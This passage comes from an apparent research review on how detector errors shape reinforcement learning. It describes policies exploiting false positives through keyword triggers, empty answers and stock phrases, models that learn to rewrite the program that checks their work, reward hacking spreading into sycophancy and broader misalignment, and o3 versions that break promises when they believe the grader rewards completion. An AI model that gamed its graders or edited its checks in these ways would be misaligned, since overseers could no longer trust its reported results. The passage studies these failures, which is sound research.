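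The curve fitted by Mitsuhashi and colleagues predicts that either error alone raises accuracy at first, by up to 8.5 points with false positives only and up to 7.9 points with false negatives only. This agrees with their claim that a moderate rate of false positives helps, but conflicts with their claim that false negatives always hurt. Gains this large from wrong verdicts are hard to believe. A simple curve fitted to the whole range of error rates may be inaccurate where one of the rates is zero. The researchers also warn against reading much into the predicted benefit of false positives.

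The smaller model's curve points the other way. This table shows the predicted change in final accuracy when only one kind of error occurs, at a rate of 50%:

| Model | False positives only | False negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +4.9 points | +2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −14.1 points | −9.7 points |

False negatives are slightly worse for the larger model, and false positives are worse for the smaller one. When Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted curves to each run's best accuracy instead of its final accuracy, the worse error type stayed the same for each model, but the smaller model's gap shrank to about one point.

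### Do base rates explain the disagreement?

Base rates could explain both the difference between the two Qwen models and the apparent conflict with Rad and colleagues. The GSM8K paper doesn't give the models' starting accuracies, but its curves show roughly where training without errors ended. The larger model reached about 61% with groups of 8 and 68% with groups of 32, while the smaller one reached about 40% and 53%. The larger model probably spent much of its training above 50%, where false negatives should do more harm than false positives. The smaller model was probably below 50% for most of its training, and Rad and colleagues' policy was far below 50% throughout.

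The pattern fits, but the evidence is weak. The averages don't show how base rates varied between problems, the two models may differ in other ways, and the larger model's curve is unreliable where it matters.

Another possible explanation is that false negatives leave more small groups with no accepted attempt, and those groups contribute nothing to GRPO training. The comparison of group sizes above shows this effect, but it can't explain the disagreement by itself. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight, the smallest size among the GSM8K study's 108 combinations, and found false negatives less harmful. If such groups were the main reason for the GSM8K result, the harm from false negatives should shrink as group size grows from 8 to 32. The 108 runs could be used to test this, but the fitted curve can't, because it adds the same amount for larger groups at all error rates.

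The calculations also suggest that empty groups would not make false negatives the worse error on hard tasks. In an extreme case described by Hou, a 1-billion-parameter model solved only 0.08% of GSM8K problems when its prompt contained no worked examples. Hou estimates that 200 training steps would produce 6,400 groups of eight answers, of which only about 40 would contain a right answer. A false negative rate of 50% would remove about half of those 40 groups. A false positive rate of 10% would keep nearly all of them but add about 3,600 groups in which every accepted answer is wrong.

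When right answers are this scarce, luck may matter more than these averages. With another prompt, the model started at 0.23%. One of Hou's runs reached 8.9% after 80 steps and another reached only 1.3%, though the detector made no errors in either. Hou attributes the gap to which few right answers each run happened to produce. False negatives would leave even fewer right answers rewarded, so some runs might never start to improve.

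Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations, but their design can't show which error is worse. They made one random decision per group about whether to reject all its successes and another about whether to accept all its failures. If only one of these happens, every attempt gets the same verdict and GRPO learns nothing. If both happen, every advantage is reversed. So a false negative rate of *a* and a false positive rate of *b* have these effects:

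| Effect on the group's advantages | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) |
| Reversed | *ab* |
| All zero | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* |

If we ignore the penalty for badly formatted answers, which barely affects the argument, swapping *a* and *b* changes nothing. Any gap between two runs with swapped rates must therefore come from chance, so these results show how much single runs vary. The best reward was 0.860 with 50% false negatives and 15% false positives, and 0.886 with the rates reversed. This gap of 2.6 points is about as large as the difference between the two types of error for the larger model in the GSM8K study.

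None of these experiments varied the base rate while keeping the model and *J* the same. A researcher could do so by sorting problems by how often one model solves them, then training that model on each set with only false positives or only false negatives. If the formula is right, false positives should do more damage than false negatives on problems the model solves less than about half the time, and less damage on the rest. The experiment would need large groups and several runs per setting, because with groups of eight the predicted difference is small enough for chance to hide it.

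## What happens when a policy learns to trigger false positives?

A policy that learns to trigger false positives can stop improving, or even lose abilities it had before training, while its training reward keeps rising. This can happen with a detector that looks good at the start. Suppose a policy's attempts at a task are of three kinds:

| Kind of attempt | Share at the start | Chance of acceptance |
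|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 20% | 90% |
| Ordinary failure | 79% | 5% |
| Special failure | 1% | 100% |

The special failure might be a robot arm stopping where it hides the object from the camera. The detector rejects 10% of successes and accepts 6.2% of failures, so *J* is 0.84.

Suppose the policy is trained by filtered imitation and, as in the earlier calculation with uniform error rates, copies the accepted attempts perfectly. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by that kind's chance of acceptance, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

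| Round | Honest successes | Ordinary failures | Special failures | Acceptance rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 79.0% | 1.0% | 23% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 78.4% | 17.2% | 4.4% | 76% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 93.1% | 1.1% | 5.7% | 90% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 93.5% | 0.1% | 6.4% | 91% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 91% | −0.10 |
| 29 | 48.5% | 0% | 51.5% | 95% | −0.10 |
| 50 | 9.3% | 0% | 90.7% | 99% | −0.10 |

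The policy improves for the first three rounds because the detector removes nearly all the ordinary failures. But almost every remaining failure is then the special kind, which the detector always accepts, so *J* is already negative when the success rate peaks. After that, the success rate falls every round while the acceptance rate rises. At round 29, the special failure becomes more common than real success.

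The outcome here depends on the false negative rate. If the detector accepted every honest success, honest successes would stay 20 times as common as special failures, and the success rate would settle at 95%. With a false negative rate of 10%, that ratio shrinks by a tenth each round. A rate of 30% would bring the crossover forward to round 9, and a rate of 1% would delay it to round 299. At the 10% rate, making the special failure ten times rarer at the start would delay the crossover only to round 51.

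Group-relative training favors the same behavior. An attempt's average advantage is positive if its chance of acceptance is above the policy's current acceptance rate. That rate starts at 23%, so training initially makes both honest successes and special failures more common. Once the rate passes 90%, honest successes have a negative average advantage, and training makes them rarer.

Whether a policy learns to trigger false positives also depends on luck. If the policy makes only 100 attempts in the first round, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a special failure. A policy that copies the accepted attempts perfectly would then never produce one.

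### Planted false positives in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues added false positives to an otherwise correct detector to see what two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, would learn. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each trained for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. Two versions of the detector accepted any answer that contained a particular word, "Certainly" in one and "python" in the other. Two others accepted wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the correct number.

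The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved on one attempt.

| Detector used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of failures | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts answers with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
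| Accepts answers with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all failures at random lowered performance by 3 to 6 points. The near-miss rules and the "Certainly" rule lowered it by 16 to 43 points, and the "python" rule left the models almost unable to do the task. The pattern was the same when the main experiments were repeated with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

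With the near-miss detectors, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. In nearly every group, all the attempts then got the same verdict, so the models had little left to learn from. They kept the arithmetic they had already learned, because getting close to the right number still takes mostly correct arithmetic.

The two keywords led to different behavior. With "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then usually solved the problem properly. With "python", it wrote Python code instead of a normal solution, although it had no way to run the code, and made up the output. In one example, it gave −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

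Given 16 attempts at each problem, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the problems at least once, almost the same as the 91.0% after training without errors. It could still do the arithmetic but did it less reliably. The model trained with "python" solved 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training, so training had destroyed an ability the model started with.

### Why one keyword was worse than another

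Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. The first is how often the model produces the trigger before training. The second is the trigger's conditional advantage, which measures whether answers that contain it tend to be better or worse than the model's other answers to the same problem:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain trigger *t*, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that answer *i* would get from an error-free detector. Suppose two of the four answers in a group are right. The right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage in that group is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

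To test the explanation, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a detector that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. The untrained model used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its answers. Four of the runs illustrate the results:

| What the phrase does | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins an addition step | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
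| Refers to a running total | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Offers to check the work | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| Repeats part of the prompt | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare at the start. Answers containing such a phrase are right more often, so even the detector's correct verdicts make the phrase more common. Once it appears in nearly every answer, the detector accepts nearly everything and learning stops.

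When the conditional advantage is negative, correct verdicts make the phrase less likely and false positives make it more likely. The outcome then depends heavily on how often the phrase appears at the start. If it appeared independently in each answer, a phrase with a frequency of 5.9% would be absent from 78% of groups of four, compared with 58% for a phrase at 12.8%. Groups without the phrase get correct verdicts, which train the model to solve problems without using it. That probably explains why the rarer phrase died out, while the more common one spread until the model repeated the prompt instead of answering.

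So the same detector can ruin one policy and leave another unharmed. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained with the "python" detector, it never wrote the word, so the detector never made a mistake and training went normally. A detector that accepted wrong answers of a certain length also did less damage. Its false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, presumably because a model can't control the length of its answer as easily as it can add a word.

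The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" fooled the detector only 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model learned to exploit the trigger. This fits the three-behavior example, because the detector accepted every right answer, so training eventually favored answering correctly over using a trigger that worked 80% of the time.

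False negatives can remove that protection. In one experiment, the detector accepted answers with "Certainly" and rejected answers in English. OLMo collapsed completely, although the "Certainly" error alone had only led to a plateau. Qwen instead switched to Chinese, which stopped it from writing "Certainly", and it learned the task after a delay.

### A narrower tolerance that did more damage

The near-miss detectors treated answers that were too high and too low alike. Egashira and colleagues also tested detectors that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. These one-sided detectors accept fewer wrong answers, so they start with a lower false positive rate and a higher *J*. Even so, the policies trained with them ended up worse, especially OLMo.

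A one-sided tolerance seems to teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the policy's answers scatter a little around the number it aims for. If the detector accepts anything from 90 to 110, the safest number to aim for is 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the safest number is 105, because a policy that aims for 100 will sometimes answer slightly low and the detector will reject those answers.

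The symmetric detector doesn't reward the policy for becoming more precise or for drifting away from the right answer. Ranking the two detectors by their error counts before training would have put them in the wrong order.

### Judges that a policy learned to fool

Real judges have weaknesses that nobody planted. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker and a small language-model judge. The judge re-examined only the answers that the rules had rejected, to recover false negatives. With an off-the-shelf judge, the policy's average score on six benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone.

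They then fine-tuned a judge for this job. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its true positive rate from 49% to 62%. But it worked worse in training. After about 450 iterations, the training reward jumped, and the oracle reward, estimated with GPT-4o, then fell steeply. The policy had begun to submit answers with no mathematical content, and the judge accepted them. The policy's benchmark score never rose above 55.6%.

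Huang and colleagues also tested a range of judges on 13 kinds of meaningless or misleading answers. Fine-tuning the judge had raised its acceptance rate for one kind from 22% to 35%. The off-the-shelf judge accepted more than 20% of several kinds, yet the policy never exploited it. The researchers suspect that the policy wasn't capable enough to find those weaknesses, in which case a stronger policy might find them.

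A judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was harder to fool. It accepted about 1% or less of most kinds of misleading answer, and when it was used to train a policy, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout. Written reasoning may give misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. But this judge was also twice the size of the one that failed and was trained differently, so its design may not be the only reason it did better.

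Plesner and colleagues compared a small judge with a large one on Python problems. Each judge read a program and predicted which unit tests it would pass, and the researchers ran the tests to measure true performance. The policy was again Qwen3 8B, which started at 0.487.

| Source of the training reward | Best test reward | Final test reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
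| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

When the policy was trained with the small judge, its test performance peaked at step 39 and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges had a true positive rate above 90%, but the small one had lower precision. This looks like a policy exploiting false positives, though the evidence isn't conclusive because there was only one run per judge, nobody identified a specific way the policy fooled the judge, and the judge's scores came from different problems than the test results. The worsening policy could also have caused the low precision, rather than the other way around.

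Gupta and Joshi describe clearer cases. In one study, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase, which the judge accepted as a solution. In another, 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the policies were stuck in this behavior within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance decided which policies found the weakness. In a third study, the researchers planted eight biases in judges. The policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

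### Rewards for following instructions

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang and colleagues also used the similarity scores described earlier to train agents. The three games they used rarely give rewards, so the similarity scores served as an extra reward for following written instructions. The table compares two versions of this reward with a standard exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Higher scores in the table are better, but they can't be compared across games.

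| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With similarity reward, based on the current image | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With similarity reward, based on recent behavior | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Both similarity rewards gave worse results than no extra reward in all three games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent was supposed to take a key and leave the room, but it collected rewards across large parts of the room and even for falling off cliffs. It also tended to repeat whatever easy action earned a reward, such as moving in a certain direction. In Minigrid, the reward model also often failed to recognize real successes, so false positives can't explain all of the poor results there.

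Huang and colleagues then compared the two errors directly, using a reward based on the game's true state. One version removed the reward from a percentage of the places that should have earned it. The other kept all the correct rewards and added rewards a tenth of the normal size at the same percentage of locations on the map. Scores fell more with the added rewards. But this isn't a comparison at equal *J*, because a map has far more wrong places than right ones. The false rewards also stayed in fixed places, where the agent could learn to find them, so the result is evidence about exploitable false positives rather than random ones.

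To remedy this, they gave a reward only once, only when the similarity was very high, and reduced it for instructions the agent seemed to be fulfilling all the time. For the reward based on the current image, these changes raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 but lowered the Crafter score from 9.4 to 8.0. Adding the exploration bonus gave a score of 0.267 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, much better than the 0.174 from the bonus alone. In Crafter, every agent with a similarity reward still did worse than one with only the exploration bonus. The researchers acknowledge that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

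### Leaky unit tests that did little harm

Systematic false positives don't always spoil training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same small coding model on 250 Python problems, using one of two sets of tests. The original set has about three tests per problem and accepts many wrong programs. The other has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained the model five times with each set, for 400 steps per run, then used the longer test sets to score the resulting models on 292 new problems.

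The leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but performance on the new problems differed by only 0.20 points. Zhang decided beforehand that a loss below 1.5 points would count as small, and the statistical upper limit on the loss was 0.75 points. Two other small models also stayed within the 1.5-point margin.

The false positives here were persistent, since the tests accepted any given wrong program every time. But the models don't seem to have learned to produce more of them. The share of accepted programs that were wrong stayed flat in two of the three models and fell in the third. Checking 16 programs per problem from the untrained model predicted quite well where wrong programs would be rewarded (a rank correlation of 0.80). On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single trick.

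Zhang notes that when right and wrong programs in the same group both pass, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor one over the other. This resembles the three-behavior example without false negatives, where the special failure survives but never overtakes honest success. The wrong programs also had little in common besides being wrong. A program that wrongly passes three particular tests doesn't help with the next problem, whereas "Certainly" works on every arithmetic problem.

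In 12% to 14% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive credit went to wrong code. Surprisingly, this did no visible damage.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. First, only about half of the apparent false positives were genuinely wrong programs. Second, training improved the model by only 2 to 3 points on new problems of the same type and less than 2 on a second benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the total improvement. Third, the runs were short and the models small, so a stronger model might still find something to exploit.

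### How rare can a harmful false positive be?

In theory, a handful of false positives can ruin training. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards, where the reward an agent observes can differ from the true one. A few corrupted situations can cause nearly the largest possible regret, meaning the gap in true reward between the agent and the best possible policy. An agent that maximizes its observed reward will go to the situation with the highest observed reward it can find and stay there. If that situation has no true value, the accuracy of the rewards elsewhere hardly matters.

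This is a worst case, and a policy has to find the corrupted situation before it can exploit it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested how much a little prior exposure to cheating matters. A language model could earn the reward either by solving a number puzzle or by changing the program that checks the solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. In a second experiment, six models first trained on example solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

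True performance stopped improving in two models and dropped in two others when cheating began. The models also cheated on coding benchmarks they hadn't trained on, although less often on harder problems, where cheating is more difficult.

### Does the habit spread to other behavior?

A model that learns to exploit one detector may also start to misbehave on tasks that don't use that detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy likewise raised the rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. The experimenters trained this model specifically to find exploits, so an ordinary policy that finds one by chance might change less.

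In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit their rewards also became misaligned in other ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced this in a simple training environment, with four or five runs per setting. Exploiting the reward increased misaligned behavior on separate tests, while training in environments built to resist exploitation reduced it.

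Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable, also helps. The exploit still works, but misalignment on other tests falls. This suggests that the spread of misalignment depends on how the model interprets the exploit, not only on which attempts get a reward. Fine-tuning the model on artificial documents intended to have the same effect didn't work, even though the model appeared to believe them.

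For this reason, the findings may not apply to every false positive. Zhang notes that the incorrect programs passing the leaky tests looked like honest attempts, without the obvious cheating seen in the Anthropic study. A robot that earns a reward because its arm happens to block the camera may be a similar case. Neither study shows that a detector's ordinary mistakes make a policy misaligned.

Training may also teach a model to aim for its grader's approval instead of success at the task. These aims are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behavior whenever the grader is right. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task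 by any means while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise.

They ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
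|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended much more on its prediction of what the grader would reward. Similar tests with harmless coding style choices showed the same trend on average, though its strength varied between tasks.

This doesn't show that false positives caused the change. Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the grader's accuracy during o3's training, and a model might learn to think about its grader even if the grader were always right. In an experiment that comes closer to testing the cause, they compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted the original's behavior by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. But the original had no further training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect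 of learning to cheat from the effect of further training.

If reinforcement learning makes models more attentive to their graders, exploitable false positives could become more dangerous as training continues. The policies in the arithmetic experiments could exploit only patterns they already produced by chance. A model that reasons about what its grader will accept could deliberately look for weaknesses, including ones its ordinary attempts would almost never reveal.

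## What does a policy learn from having its successes rejected?

False negatives can make a policy learn more slowly, switch to whatever form of success the detector accepts, or never learn the tasks on which the detector rejects everything. They rarely teach a policy to fail, because they don't reward failure. The damage can be worse when the detector trains alongside the policy, because some of these detectors are trained with the policy's own successes as examples of failure.

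### Groups that lose their only success

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a task that it solves 10% of the time. If the detector makes no errors, the chance that it accepts at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If it randomly rejects half of all successes, it accepts 5% of attempts, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. When the detector rejects all eight attempts, the policy learns nothing from them under group-relative training.

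| Base rate | Chance of an accepted success, no errors | Chance with half of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 34% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 90% |

The loss is greatest on difficult tasks. At a base rate of 1%, the detector's errors remove about half of the groups the policy could have learned from, compared with a tenth at a base rate of 50%.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, but errors on the same problem tend to occur together. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, using 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. At that correlation, eight answers give about as much information about the errors as 1.7 independent answers would. The correlation was 0.69 for answers containing square roots but only 0.09 for answers with stray spaces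 at the end. That makes sense if a square root appears in nearly every right answer to a problem, while a stray space appears only in some. Xin cautions that the correlation may partly reflect how hard the problems are. For example, a problem that the model never solves can't produce any false negatives.

False negatives remove more of the training signal when they are concentrated on particular problems. Suppose the detector still rejects half of all successes, but now rejects every right answer to half of the problems. The average chance of an accepted success is then 28% instead of 34%, and extra attempts at the rejected problems don't help.

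Real training loses many groups in this way. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 difficult mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no right answer for about 50% of the problems, but language models that re-examined the same answers found none for only 35%. The gap narrowed later in training.

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false negatives slow learning. They define "learnability" at training step *k* as the KL divergence between the policy before and after the update:

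$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{k-1} \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

A bigger policy change therefore counts as more learning. They prove that every step changes the policy more with correct rewards than with false negatives, provided that each step with correct rewards raises the success rate but does not double it.

This argument is weaker than their measurements, because a large update isn't necessarily in the right direction. The proof also assumes that an update doesn't change the gap between the success rates with and without errors. That can't be true throughout training, because a policy that has nearly finished learning gets tiny updates while one that has fallen behind may still get large ones.

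### Moving to forms the detector accepts

A policy can avoid systematic rejections if it sometimes succeeds in a form the detector accepts. Only those successes earn a reward, so training makes that form more common and the false negative rate falls. The policy can't avoid random rejections.

Egashira and colleagues tested this on the arithmetic problems described earlier. After training with correct verdicts, models often use a formatting mark that opens a displayed formula. One detector rejected right answers that contained this mark, and another rejected right answers that lacked it. The table shows the share of new problems solved on one attempt.

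| Detector used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects right answers with the mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |

Three of the four format tests lowered scores by half a point or less, which supports the researchers' conclusion that systematic false negatives mainly delay learning. The exception is OLMo, whose score fell 8.9 points when the detector required the mark. It isn't clear why, since the model tends to adopt this mark anyway. Randomly rejecting half of the right answers lowered OLMo's score even more, perhaps because no change of format could prevent those rejections.

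A more extreme detector rejected every answer that a language-identification program classified as English. Its false negative rate started near 100%, but the models learned the task after a longer delay than in the format tests. Qwen again switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the program misidentify the language.

A few accepted answers can be enough to start this process. Suppose a model solves 20% of the problems and writes 1% of its answers in another language, whether or not they are right. The detector would then accept one answer in 500. Each training step in this experiment used 256 answers, so the model would get a reward about once every two steps. The only accepted answer in a group of four has an advantage of +1.73, which reinforces both the right answer and the use of the other language.

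Whether the new form matters depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their final answers in a box because the checker Math-Verify looks for one. This habit is probably harmless. Correct answers in Chinese are less useful to someone who only reads English, even though the oracle reward in this experiment counts them as successes. Similarly, if a robot's detector recognizes a closed drawer only when the arm ends up in the expected position, the robot will probably learn to finish there.

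### When the detector rejects a whole kind of task

If the detector rejects every success on some kind of task, the policy can't switch to a form of success that the detector accepts. Egashira and colleagues point out that training on those tasks can then do no better than plateau, though they didn't test this. For example, if a checker can't parse intervals, a policy can improve on problems about intervals only through what it learns from other problems.

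*TinyV* comes closest to testing what happens when such rejections are corrected. In the audit mentioned earlier, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, and 42% of the problems with a rejected answer had at least one correct answer rejected. The most common causes were words in the answer, formatting and differences in notation. Xu and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also called TinyV, to re-examine rejected answers during policy training, which added 6% overhead.

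The researchers trained two policies on 5,000 problems already known to produce false negatives, so the test favored the repair. They also built HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check.

| Policy and detector | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.64% | 72.40% | 44.58% | 31.65% | 51.82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.68% | 73.40% | 43.37% | 32.40% | 54.46% |
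| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.65% | 79.80% | 48.19% | 38.04% | 57.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.08% | 80.80% | 53.01% | 37.00% | 59.97% |

Correcting the false rejections raised the average by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, where accuracy rose by 10 points. The other three scores changed by about a point or less. This suggests that the false negatives mainly reduced accuracy on the kinds of problems where they occurred, and had little effect on general mathematical ability.

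Part of the 10-point gain could come from errors shared between training and evaluation. Language models labeled TinyV's training data and also graded HardVerify-Math. If the labeling and grading models accept some of the same wrong answers, the policy could score higher without solving more problems. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported.

Leaving out hard-to-check problems doesn't seem to be a good alternative. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems with simple answers, which rules can check reliably. It scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6% after training on the hard-to-check problems with the rules alone. The two sets of problems may differ in other ways, but this suggests that a policy can learn something from hard-to-check problems even when the detector rejects many of its right answers.

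### Fewer ways to succeed

Systematic false negatives should also make unusual solutions disappear. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim. It succeeds with the handle in 15% of its attempts and with the rim in 5%. The detector accepts 90% of the handle successes but only 45% of the rim successes, perhaps because its training data contained few rim grasps. If the policy learns to imitate the accepted attempts perfectly in each round, the ratio of rim to handle successes halves every round. After five rounds, the rim's share of successes falls from 25% to about 1%.

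Group-relative training has a similar effect. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, the robot succeeds once with the handle grasp and once with the rim grasp, but the detector accepts only the handle grasp. The handle attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, while the rim attempt gets −0.38, the same as the six failures. Training on this group still makes success more likely overall, but it pushes the policy away from the rim grasp.

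There is little direct evidence for this effect. The clearest example is Qwen's switch to Chinese, but that changed the language of the answers and may not have changed the method. No published robot experiment seems to have tested whether false negatives reduce the variety of a robot's strategies.

It is also hard to blame narrowing on false negatives, because it happens with correct verdicts too. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, trained language models on five kinds of problems with several right solutions, such as coloring a graph so that connected points have different colors. A program checked each answer and identified which solution it used. The researchers then calculated the probability that two right answers to the same problem would be different solutions:

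$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of right answers that use solution *c*. If a model uses six solutions equally often, this is 0.83. If it uses one of them 95% of the time and the others 1% each, it is about 0.10.

For Qwen2.5-3B, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five kinds of problems. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the methods, it could do so for only 22. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which slightly more common solutions appear more often in the samples and so get more reinforcement, until the rarer ones stop appearing.

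Even random false negatives could speed up this loop. A solution that makes up 2% of attempts has a 28% chance of appearing in a group of 16, but if the detector rejects half of all successes, the solution has only a 15% chance of earning a reward in that group.

*The Illusion of Diversity* reports a small test of random errors. With 10% false negatives, the share of problems that a GRPO-trained model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, only slightly more than the 0.6-point drop in average accuracy mentioned earlier. We might expect a larger drop over 32 attempts if the model had become much less varied, but this is only a rough test because solving a problem at least once doesn't require several different solutions. The paper also shows mathematically that random false negatives reduce its reward for variety among accepted answers in proportion to their rate, so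 10% false negatives make that reward 10% smaller.

d'Aliberti and colleagues counteract narrowing by saving one example of each correct solution the policy finds and training on all of them equally. This raised both accuracy and variety. But it can save only solutions that the detector accepts, so it can't protect a solution that the detector always rejects.

Their problems would suit a direct test. An experimenter could make the detector reject one valid solution, then compare the trained policy with one trained on correct verdicts. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), which studies a number puzzle whose solutions can all be listed, suggests a follow-up because it distinguishes never starting a solution from failing to finish it. The experimenter could supply the first step of the rejected solution and see whether the policy completes the rest. If it did, training would have changed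 the policy's habits without destroying its ability to carry out that solution.

### Detectors that learn to reject the policy

Adversarial imitation trains the detector alongside the policy, unlike the cases so far, where the detector stays the same while the policy learns. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A detector called a discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the policy's attempts, and the policy earns more reward when its attempts look like the expert's. Nobody has to label successes and failures.

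Like VICE, the robot detector described earlier, GAIL treats all of the policy's attempts as negative examples, so it mislabels more and more successes as the policy improves.

An ideal discriminator could handle this. If it receives only whether an attempt succeeded, and trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and attempts, its estimated probability that a success came from the expert is 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the policy's success rate. This falls from 1 to 0.5 as the policy improves, but the estimate for a failure stays at 0, so success always scores higher. Real discriminators receive much more information, so they can learn to recognize the demonstrations by irrelevant details, such as the lighting, and then score the policy's successes as low as its failures.

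*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measures how much harm this does. The experiments used BabyAI, a simple grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". One version of GAIL used the simulator to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples. The policy never received the simulator's success labels. The table gives success rates with the smallest set of demonstrations, about 2,000 to 5,500 per task.

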